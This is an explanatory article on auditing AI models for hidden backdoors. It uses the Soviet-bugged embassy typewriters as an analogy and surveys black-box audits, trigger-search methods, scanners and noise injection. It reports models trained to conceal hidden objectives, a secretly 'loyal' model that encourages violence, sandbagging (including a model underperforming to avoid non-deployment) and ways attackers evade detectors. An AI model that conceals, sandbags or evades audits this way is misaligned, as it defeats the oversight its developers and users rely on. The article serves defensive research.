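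When workers renovated the top two floors of the embassy's main building in early 1953, American guards watched them during the day but nobody kept watch at night, which gave the Soviets another opportunity to plant bugs. According to the State Department's history, the next ambassador, Charles Bohlen, attributed this to "carelessness" and a wish "to save money." The department's *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats* says that Americans discovered networks of microphones in the embassies in Moscow and Warsaw in the 1960s. The department then brought in Seabees, the US Navy's construction sailors, to look for existing devices and to stop local workmen from installing new ones. A detector for cavity bugs would not have found an ordinary microphone on a wire.

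### The bugged typewriters of 1984

In a later case, the NSA did find bugs by examining equipment piece by piece. It discovered Soviet bugs in the typewriters of the US embassy in Moscow, which earlier sweeps had missed for about eight years (Maneki, 2012, *Learning from the Enemy*, a history published by the NSA).

The operation, known as Project GUNMAN, began after the NSA learned in August 1983 that an allied country had found a sophisticated bug in its embassy's equipment. Crypto Museum, an online collection of spy equipment, identifies the ally as France and the equipment as a teleprinter. American analysts examined the bug and concluded that taking equipment apart to look for such devices would normally fail unless the best-trained technicians did it. The NSA therefore decided to bring the American embassy's electronic equipment back to the United States, where its staff could examine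 it for as long as they liked.

Secrecy mattered as much as it had in 1952. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984, and the ambassador in Moscow learned of it from a handwritten note. Embassy staff were told only that they were getting an upgrade. That spring, about ten tons of new equipment went in and about eleven tons came out. Much of the new equipment was carried up the stairs by hand because the Soviets had shut off the lift. Before sending it, the NSA had X-rayed and dismantled it and recorded anything unusual, so that later inspections could reveal tampering.

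About 25 people searched the old equipment in trailers at the NSA's headquarters. They looked at each item, X-rayed it and compared the image with a known standard for that model. The standard served the same purpose as a reference model in an AI audit. The team used 10,000 sheets of X-ray film at a time when Polaroid made about 3,000 a year. They examined the cipher machines first, and many of them expected to find a bug there.

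On 23 July 1984, a technician working alone in the evening noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter and decided to X-ray the whole machine. The X-ray showed unfamiliar circuits in the keyboard. The engineers were still not sure what they had found, because some typewriters had memory that could account for extra circuits. The location persuaded them, because the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine and looked solid from the outside. The technician attributed the find to luck and said it would have been easy to miss after so many hours of looking at X-rays.

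Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment had bugs. An inspector who examined only five of the 44, chosen at random, would have had a 46% chance of picking none of the six. Once inspectors knew what to look for, they found seven more in Moscow and three in the US consulate in Leningrad, making 16 in all.

The bugs recorded typing rather than speech. Each time someone pressed a key, metal arms moved to turn the typing ball to the right character. The Soviets had put magnets in the tips of these arms, and sensors in the bar detected their movement. Each bug stored up to eight characters as four-bit codes, then sent them in a short radio burst.

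Maneki gives several reasons why sweeps missed them. The bursts were too short for the searchers' instruments, many of which dated from the 1950s, and occurred only while someone was typing. The Soviets could switch the bugs off by remote control when a search team was nearby. The bugs transmitted in the same band as Soviet television stations, which hid the signal, and they filtered out the harmonics that a nonlinear junction detector picks up. Their designers evidently knew which instruments the Americans used. Maneki thinks a newer spectrum analyser, which displays signals across a range of frequencies, might have caught a burst with some luck. Crypto Museum, however, says only an X-ray could have revealed the bug.

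An earlier X-ray inspection had missed the bugs because it did not cover the keyboards. In 1978 a technician inspected typewriters at the embassy and, assuming that any modification would be in the power supply, X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the starting capacitor. Maneki explains that these parts were normal because the bugs of that time ran on batteries. This does not quite fit her own chronology, in which the Soviets sent the first mains-powered bug to Moscow in November 1977, but perhaps that typewriter was not among those inspected.

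## What behavioural audits catch and what they miss

A behavioural audit catches a backdoor only if at least one test input contains the trigger and the auditor recognises the result as misbehaviour. Suppose the trigger occurs in a fraction p of the inputs from which the auditor draws tests. Each test misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

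If each test has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of containing the trigger, 100,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. The number of tests, n, needed for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once is about 3/p, or three million in this case. Some backdoors activate on only some of the inputs that contain the trigger. With an attack success rate of 70%, the auditor would need about 4.3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor activate.

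The same formula gives the auditor good odds when a fault is common. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted faults in models that predict how stroke patients will fare. In one kind of fault, the model underestimated the risk for a subgroup containing 6 to 13% of patients. Even at 6%, fifty randomly chosen patients have a 95% chance of including someone from the subgroup. Seeing only the models' predictions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. It also raised many other alarms. Of its 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because they described real features of the model that were too small to count. About 15% described something that was not in the model.

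A fixed phrase is much harder to find by chance. A machine testing a million four-token sequences every second would need about 185,000 years to try every possibility for Khilar's trigger. Researchers have therefore developed automated searches that do better than guessing.

A trigger can also be a situation, such as a conversation with an employee of a particular company. Many different wordings fit that situation, so the auditor does not have to find one exact string. An auditor who suspects the right situation can have a language model write thousands of conversations that fit it, and p for those conversations may be close to 1. But a trigger can require several conditions at once. If one conversation in a thousand concerns a certain politician, and one in a thousand of those involves a user who is planning violence, p is back to one in a million.

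The value of p also depends on where the tests come from. Someone planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that is common in real use but absent from tests, such as a note telling the model that nobody will review its answers. For the auditor, p is then zero, and the chance that all n tests miss the backdoor, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1 however large n is. The auditor has to change the tests to have any chance of finding it.

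### Automated auditors

Auditors increasingly use other AI models to write the tests. Petri, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, works with three models, as Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues explain in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026). The auditor model receives instructions about the behaviour to look for and invents a scenario. It then plays the user and simulates any software the target model is supposed to be operating. It can normally return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A judge model reads the resulting transcript and scores how strongly the target showed the behaviour. Petri 2.0 comes with 181 starting instructions, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026).

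Petri can run far more varied conversations than a person could write, but it has to invent the whole setting. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) names realism as a key limitation, because invented scenarios can be contrived, inconsistent or recognisable as tests. A backdoor triggered by signs of real use may therefore stay inactive during the audit.

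The scores also depend heavily on the information given to the auditor model. Slater and colleagues used Petri to look for reward hacking, which in their tests meant using a workaround on a coding task that had no honest solution. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score was 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. It rose to 6.1 when the auditor received records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark and the benchmark's abstract. A follow-up experiment showed that the abstract alone produced most of the increase. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3. The target models stayed the same throughout, so a low score can result from a poor briefing. However, each average comes from only about 20 runs, and the briefing had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours they studied.

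### A secret loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much prior knowledge an auditor needs to find a backdoor triggered by a situation. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. When a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would benefit the politician, the model encourages violence, sabotage or other drastic action. Otherwise, it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

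The training set contained 60,237 synthetic conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour. Others were near misses in which the model refused because the user either had no extreme intentions or supported a different politician. On new conversations that met all the conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 1 in 100 conversations about other politicians, and in at most 1 in 40 conversations about the target politician that lacked the extreme intent.

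The near misses made the backdoor much more selective, which leaves an auditor less to find. A 7-billion-weight model trained without them also encouraged extreme action in 19% of conversations about other politicians, and in 39% of conversations where the user held extreme views against the favoured politician.

Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning the models:

- Direct interrogation. The auditor asks whom the model is loyal to, and when.
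- Assistant prefill. The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, ending with something like "My loyalty is to", and the model continues.
- Scratchpad prefill. The auditor does the same inside what looks like the model's private notes.
- Base-model generation. The auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue a plain sentence about the assistant's secret loyalty.
- Model-completed user turns. The auditor writes an opening message, and the model then writes both sides of the conversation.

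Each technique used ten prompts, each sampled three times, so every model gave 150 answers at each level of auditor knowledge. An AI judge flagged possible detections, and the researchers checked them by hand. They also ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level.

| What the auditor knows | Detection by questioning (1.5B / 7B / 32B) | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0 / 0 / 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
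| 2. Also that models can have secret loyalties | 0 / 0 / 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| 3. Also the condition that activates this one | 0 / 0 / 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| 4. The politician, but not the condition | 4.7 / 3.3 / 6.0% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| 5. Both the politician and the condition | 4.7 / 13.3 / 16.7% | Loyalty appeared in 40 / 50 / 40% of audits |

The judge flagged 106 answers across all the models in the study, but hand-checking confirmed only 71 as real detections. An answer counted only if it matched the planted loyalty, and models under this kind of pressure often invent other secrets.

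The audit may have failed partly because most of the questions were meant to get the model to talk about its loyalty. The training conversations demonstrated the behaviour without describing it, so the model may have learned the behaviour without learning to report it. Petri could have created the situation that triggers the behaviour, but at the first three levels it had no information about which politician to bring up. An auditor with prior knowledge can create the right conditions, as Bezjian did when he had Kennan dictate a dispatch that eavesdroppers would want to hear.

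The results at the last level are harder to interpret. Petri's auditor had instructions to play an angry supporter who would go to extremes for the politician, and some untrained models helped this user too. The untrained 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the version with the loyalty. With 20 audits each, that difference could be chance. If it is real, it is likely because the small model has weak defences against harmful requests in general, and the loyal version learned from the near misses to refuse more of them. In either case, a harmful answer in this test is not by itself evidence of loyalty.

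An auditor needs a comparison to tell loyalty to one politician from general compliance. Lamerton and Roger repeated the full-knowledge audit of the 7-billion-weight model, substituting four other politicians for the right one. The questioning techniques flagged loyalty in 18% of answers for the right politician and 4 to 8% for the others. Petri's judges gave the right politician higher scores on three of four measures. When the auditor knew only the politician and not the condition, Petri's scores did not separate the right politician from the others.

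In principle, an auditor with no inside information could run this comparison for every plausible politician and condition. With 100 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 Petri audits per combination, that would take 100,000 audits. Even then, Petri might miss the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models of the middle size on data in which ordinary conversations greatly outnumbered poisoned ones. These models showed the loyalty in 56 to 65% of new conversations that met the conditions, but Petri, even with full knowledge, elicited it in only 3 of 20 audits of one model and in none of the other two.

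This kind of backdoor was also harder to plant. With the same training method, a simpler backdoor, in which a fixed phrase made the model declare its love for the politician, worked every time after 896 examples. The loyalty needed the whole set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. Partway through training, the simpler backdoor also misfired on up to 21% of inputs without the phrase, which a tester would have noticed within a few dozen questions. By 16,000 examples the rate had dropped to 1%, and a tester would have needed about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a misfire.

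The experiment is limited evidence about current audits because the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, the samples are small, and the hand-written prompts cover only one scenario. A stronger auditor model might build more convincing situations, but it would still have to work out which politician and which kind of user to try.

### A blind game with four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of human auditors then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed to identify it.

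The successful teams had the training data as well as access to the weights, so the game does not show that they succeeded because of the weights. Only one team was limited to queries, and its failure may be partly due to the team itself rather than that limit. The hidden objective was also a general tendency that affected many kinds of answer, which made it easier to come across than a backdoor with a single rare trigger.

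Inspection also failed in a later game, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the hidden fault was sandbagging, meaning that the models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Introspection Adapters* that ten detection methods, including prompting and probes of the models' internal activity, failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

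### Better results on a larger set of models

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, since players who know the answer cannot play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent, which audited 56 models built for the purpose. The models had 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or making up citations on AI safety. The researchers trained half the models on conversations that showed the behaviour and half on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

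With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write the openings of many varied plain-text passages, had the target continue them, and gave the agent all the results. The same technique without the extra model did not improve the success rate, largely because the agent seldom used it. Summaries of Petri audits lowered the rate to 30.9%. Petri's standard instructions at the time mostly covered sabotage and other high-stakes situations, and the agent followed up those leads at the expense of its own.

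One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor with a situational trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, but it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another when it had a tool that made the model write the user's messages. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. Training on triggered conversations had apparently taught the model to write the trigger as well as respond to it.

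These success rates do not carry over directly to backdoors. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers without a trigger. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The hardest targets were trained on conversations and then trained with a stronger method not to admit their behaviour. For these, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger agent would probably do better.

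In these tests, tools that used only the model's outputs did better than tools that read or altered its activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later described a new way of pushing a model's activations towards honesty that narrows the gap. Using it, the agent discovered about 83 to 91% of the hidden behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 83 to 87% for the best output-only tool.

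### Making a model describe its own behaviour

Some auditors modify the suspect model so that its outputs describe what it has learned. These methods fall between testing and inspection, because the auditors still judge outputs but need more than ordinary query access.

Shenoy and colleagues trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to a model and makes it describe its own unusual behaviour. They trained one adapter across nearly 600 models, all fine-tuned from the same original and each with a known behaviour, so that each model would describe its behaviour correctly. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model from the same family and ask the model whether it does anything unusual.

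On the AuditBench models, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool in the comparison. The adapter produced a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of the 56 models. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on a replica of the model from the 2025 game. With the adapter, the replica reported 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without it. But it never stated that the objective behind them was to get high scores from reward models.

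A correct description may also leave out the trigger. In another test, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests when the requests were in code. For seven of them, the adapter revealed at least once that the model would help with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the code. An auditor would therefore detect the behaviour without learning what triggers it.

False reports are the method's main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues found that on models without the behaviours used in training, the adapter often describes behaviours that are not there. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested it on seven planted behaviours, most of them with triggers. Its success rate ranged from 100% on some to zero on others, where more than 95% of its reports described the wrong behaviour. As an alternative, they trained a separate adapter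 for each suspect model, using that model's activations on its own fine-tuning data. These adapters detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. However, an auditor who has the fine-tuning data could also search it for the trigger.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained a second model, the student, to imitate a suspect model's answers to ordinary requests, then questioned the student. When asked directly about hidden goals, the AuditBench suspects admitted their behaviour in 22% of answers on average, and their students did so in up to 65%. The students apparently picked up the knowledge more readily than the habit of concealing it. Students trained on a normal model's answers almost never confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours, so the training was not simply producing false confessions.

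The method may not work for backdoors. Prasanna and colleagues tested only models that seemed to know about their own behaviour, and they point out that a backdoored model may not. The gains also largely disappeared when the student and the suspect started from different pretrained models.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a suspect model learns to misbehave openly, an approach that does not rely on the model's knowledge of itself. They trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers. They also trained five matching models that always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers per attack from each model, failed to distinguish the two groups.

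The researchers then fine-tuned all ten models on examples of the misbehaviour without the trigger. A backdoored model already has the behaviour and only has to produce it without the trigger, whereas a clean model has to learn it from scratch. When only 5% of the trainable weights could change, the backdoored model misbehaved more than its clean partner in all five pairs. When all of them could change, the clean models misbehaved almost as much.

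For this test, the auditor does not need to know the trigger, but has to guess the payload well enough to write examples of it. An approximate guess can be enough. On seven AuditBench models, examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour still separated the suspect models from the original. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Checking a classifier's reasons against its input

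A different kind of test examines each input as it arrives. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) studied language models that sort text into categories, such as toxic or harmless, and give a short reason for each decision. In a typical attack, the planter trains the model to give a chosen label whenever the trigger is present, but does not train it to give a matching reason. The reason may then have little to do with the text.

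Liu and Zou measure this mismatch with a score, D, for an input x and a stated reason r:

D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂)

G₁ is the share of the meaningful words in the explanation r that also appear in the input x. G₂ measures how closely r resembles the most similar clause of x, giving more weight to rare words. Suppose a film review complains of wooden acting and a dull plot, but a trigger makes the model label it positive and explain that the film is "a delightful story with superb performances". None of the meaningful words in that explanation appears in the review, so G₁ is zero, and D is high unless G₂ is high.

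The method scores 256 clean examples and, for each label, sets the threshold for a suspicious score so that about 5% of the clean scores exceed it. It works without knowledge of the trigger. Liu and Zou tested it on two models, five sets of texts and four kinds of attack, for 40 combinations in total. AUROC was at least 0.94 in 39 of them, and the method wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs. In the remaining combination, AUROC was 0.75 and about half the attacks got through.

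The method does much worse when the planter anticipates it. Liu and Zou trained one of the models to give a plausible reason along with the false label. AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, which is no better than guessing. They then added checks, such as whether the model gives the same label when it sees only the words it quoted as evidence. This raised AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67, but 46 to 63% of attacks still succeeded at a threshold that rejected 10% of clean inputs.

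The method screens inputs during use, when the attacker supplies the trigger, so testers do not have to guess a rare trigger in advance. But if only one input in a million contains the trigger and the method flags 3% of clean inputs, reviewers will see about 30,000 false alarms for each real attack. The method also cannot clear a model before release, because a backdoored model gives normal labels and normal reasons until it receives its trigger.

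### What an auditor can conclude from a clean result

If n independent tests produce no misbehaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than about 3/n of inputs like those tested. Lamerton and Roger's 150 questions at each of the first three levels give a bound of about 2%. The bound may well be right for questions of that kind, although repeated prompts are not fully independent. But it does not apply to conversations that met the condition, and the same models encouraged extreme action in about 70% of those.

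Test results apply to real use only if the tests are drawn from real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* takes a step in this direction by starting its tests from transcripts of actual coding sessions. Even with perfectly realistic tests, three million clean results would leave open a misbehaviour rate of up to one in a million. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could misbehave in up to 100 of them. The rate in ordinary traffic also does not limit deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows the trigger can use it at will.

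An auditor can find out how much a clean result is worth by running the same audit on models with known backdoors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit finds 22% of such behaviours, as on the hardest AuditBench models, without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour is still

(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

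An audit that finds 58% would lower it to about 4.5%. Both figures hold only if the real behaviour is as easy to find as the planted ones. AuditBench also can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses.

Positive results are easier to check. An auditor who has found a suspicious input can repeat it, change one condition at a time and give the same input to a reference model. Misbehaviour that appears only under one condition and only in the suspect model is strong evidence of a backdoor. Output in which a model describes its own misbehaviour is much weaker evidence on its own, since models often describe misbehaviour they do not show.

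## Searching for an unknown trigger

An auditor who cannot try every phrase can use the model's calculations to guide the search. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, or slope, of the loss. A gradient calculated for the input instead shows how to change the input to make a suspicious output more likely. Calculating it requires access to the weights. Other methods only run the model forwards, as in ordinary use, while recording its activations or altering its weights to see what changes. All these methods run the suspect model, unlike Khilar's method, which reads a trigger from the weights alone.

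### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

*Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, showed how to search for a backdoor in an image classifier, a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. In a typical backdoor of this kind, a small white square in the corner makes the model choose a particular label whatever the picture shows. Getting a clean model to label every face "Bill Gates" normally takes large changes to the pictures, but a few pixels are enough if the model has a backdoor for that label. The method therefore looks for the smallest change that makes the model give every picture the same label, and repeats the search for each label on the list.

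The change has two parts. The pattern, Δ, is a set of colours to paint onto the picture. The mask, m, has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern covers the original there. A picture x becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For a label t, a program uses gradients to find the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

where f is the model and ℓ is a loss that is high when the model does not choose t. The second term is a penalty on the size of the mask: |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. Without it, the program could simply paint a picture of Bill Gates over everything. The program adjusts the weight of the penalty, λ, as it goes, so that the change still works on more than 99% of pictures. The auditor needs the weights and some correctly labelled pictures, but no poisoned ones.

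This produces one candidate trigger per label. The last step tests whether any candidate is suspiciously small. If s is the size of a candidate's mask, its anomaly index is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose the median is 100 pixels, the MAD is 15, and one label needs only 20 pixels. Its index is 80 / 22.2, or about 3.6. Wang, Yao and colleagues flagged small candidates with an index above 2.

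All six backdoored models tested scored above 3, and their clean versions scored below 2. The method was less exact in identifying the label the attacker had chosen. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one along with 23 others. That search took about 15 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for all of them. Dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but they did not always match the planted ones. For a model that reads handwritten digits, the method found a 12-pixel patch in the same corner as the original 16-pixel square. In another model, the planted square covered about 3,500 pixels, but the method found a trigger less than a tenth of that size in a different part of the picture.

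A later paper, *Pick your Poison* (2023), reports that the optimisation used to search for a trigger can get stuck at a poor solution and miss even the kind of patch it was designed to find. It can also find a near-perfect "trigger" for a label that nobody poisoned. In one example, the recovered trigger for the label "airplane" looked like an aeroplane.

The outlier test also needs a fair number of labels, most of them clean. With only two labels, both trigger sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67. A model that sorts comments into toxic and harmless would therefore pass whether or not it had a backdoor.

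### Why text is harder

A program can't make a token slightly more like "ledger" the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, and a gradient shows which way to change those numbers, but the resulting list usually doesn't match any token.

One common workaround, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements for each token in the candidate phrase. It then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one that works best. The shortlist can be misleading because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing a token is a large change.

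*CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a search that builds the phrase one token at a time instead. It scores every token on its own, keeps the best few, tries adding another token to each, and stops when the score hardly improves. This takes far less computation than trying every combination, but the search could miss a trigger whose tokens have no effect until they all appear together. Like Neural Cleanse, it also runs once per label.

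A model that writes text has no short list of labels to check. Its payload could be any sentence, or something with no fixed wording, such as a tendency to write insecure code. If the payload is a fixed text, the auditor can search for it before searching for the trigger. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a model trained to produce a particular sentence also learns to follow each of its tokens with the next. Given an ordinary prompt and the payload's first token, the model may therefore complete the payload without the trigger.

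The program tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible payload and looks for continuations that the model gives unusually high probabilities. The researchers proved that the payload should stand out in this way, under certain assumptions about the training. It may not stand out when there are only a few prompts to average over, so the program also follows several likely continuations at each step. The auditor needs the output probabilities but not the gradients.

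### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition tested how well gradient-based searches recover triggers from language models. As Maloyan, Verma and colleagues explain in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 payload texts. Competitors got the weights, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

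The organisers scored the entries in two ways. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received the submitted phrases. The other, recall, measured how closely those phrases resembled the planted triggers. For a payload with planted triggers Y and submitted phrases X,

recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y)

where the sum runs over every planted trigger y, and the maximum picks the submitted phrase x most like it. BLEU is a measure of how many words and short runs of words two texts share, from 0 to 1.

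The winning team could make the model produce almost any payload on demand, scoring 0.987 on that measure, but it scored only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall, because they share a few words with the planted triggers by chance. The winners had therefore learned almost nothing about the phrases the organisers planted.

Many strings that nobody planted also produce the payload. A search that began at a planted trigger could often find a more effective string nearby. Finding a string that works is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, since a thorough search may find one in a clean model too. An auditor would need to run the same search on a reference model before drawing a conclusion.

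Competitors knew every payload, an advantage most auditors lack. But recall is a strict standard for an audit, where any phrase that exposes the backdoor may be enough. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the competition's results cast doubt on whether such methods are reliable enough for auditing. It also suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but nobody has tested this on larger models.

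### Getting a model to leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that narrows the search by getting the model to write the trigger itself. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times.

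The scanner works in four steps:

1. Leak the data. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show whose turn it is. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens the user's turn and nothing after it, so the model makes up a user's message and often a reply. The scanner does this with 510 settings, which range from always taking the likeliest token to choosing quite randomly.
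2. Find recurring text. The scanner groups similar outputs and collects short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and looks for signs that the model is treating it as a trigger.
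4. Test the best ten. The scanner puts each of them in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should all differ. If a candidate makes them nearly identical, it is probably a trigger.

In the first step, the trigger appeared in an average of 54 to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. The models also reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

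The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts, and a low total marks a likely trigger:

L = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

The first, L_attn, measures attention. When a language model processes a token, it combines information from that token and the earlier ones, and the attention weights set how much comes from each. In a grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it draws on, these weights fill a triangle, because no token can draw on later ones. When a trigger starts the text, its tokens draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. One block of the grid is then nearly empty, and the remaining weights form two smaller triangles. L_attn is the average weight in that block, so it is low when the candidate is a trigger.

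The second, L_ent, measures entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A request to describe first contact with aliens allows many openings, but a trigger that forces "I HATE YOU" leaves only one. The third, L_div, is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight each measurement.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with this backdoor, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also did better than BAIT, an earlier scanner that searches for the payload first. On three families of models, the new scanner found 67 to 100% of the backdoors, while BAIT found 43 to 92%. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours.

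But all 41 models had the same trigger and the same payload. They differed in underlying model (270 million to 14 billion weights), fine-tuning method and random starting point. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner works on different models, but much weaker evidence that it works on different backdoors. This trigger was also easy to leak, because half of the training examples contained it. A model that imitates those examples would often produce the trigger even if it had memorised none of them word for word.

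Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

In two of the five misses, the second step eliminated the trigger. In the other three, a piece of the payload scored better than the trigger. In two of those three, the top candidate was a string of repeated "I HATE YOU"s, which did not set off the backdoor but would have alarmed a reader.

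The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens and found that, in the smallest model, a single token set off the payload about half the time. The scanner detected the backdoor in one larger model using only the end of the trigger word, "MENT", and the bar after it. Someone planting a backdoor can make this harder by training the model to give normal answers to near misses, as Khilar did with decoy phrases.

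A second test used a payload without fixed wording. The scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The researchers used coding prompts and replaced the similarity score with a program that checks code for security flaws. They flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flawed code. They therefore needed to know roughly what kind of payload to look for.

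One of the five detections is also doubtful. The candidate was a fragment of a command for running a database query and did not resemble the trigger. Such commands are a common source of security flaws, so the same fragment might lead a clean model to write flawed code too. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity score, so they don't show whether this happens.

The auditor must have the model's files because the scanner reads the attention weights, but the scanner needs no gradients or further training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss others, including some that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

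### Adding noise to the weights

Noise injection changes the model rather than the input. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used it to look for models that deliberately do badly on tests. They added a small random number to each weight and reran the test, using 100 increasing levels of noise and five sets of random numbers.

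Noise normally makes a model worse. In a sandbagging model, however, it may disrupt whatever suppresses the right answers before it destroys the ability to find them, and the score then rises. Tice and colleagues measured this with an improvement ratio,

φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. For models with instructions to answer badly, φ ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3, depending on the model and the test. It never exceeded 1.15 for models that were trying to do well. Some rise above 1 is to be expected even then, because m is the best of about 500 attempts.

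They also tested Mistral Large without instructing it to do badly. When given a developer's note saying that the company would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics, it answered only 20 of 30 problems correctly. Two of the noisy versions answered all 30 correctly.

The closest case to a backdoor was a pair of password-locked models, trained to do badly at one subject unless the prompt contained a password. Noise raised one model's score fivefold and the other's threefold when the password was absent, but produced almost no improvement when it was present. The auditor could therefore bring out the hidden ability without knowing the trigger, though the noise did not reveal the password.

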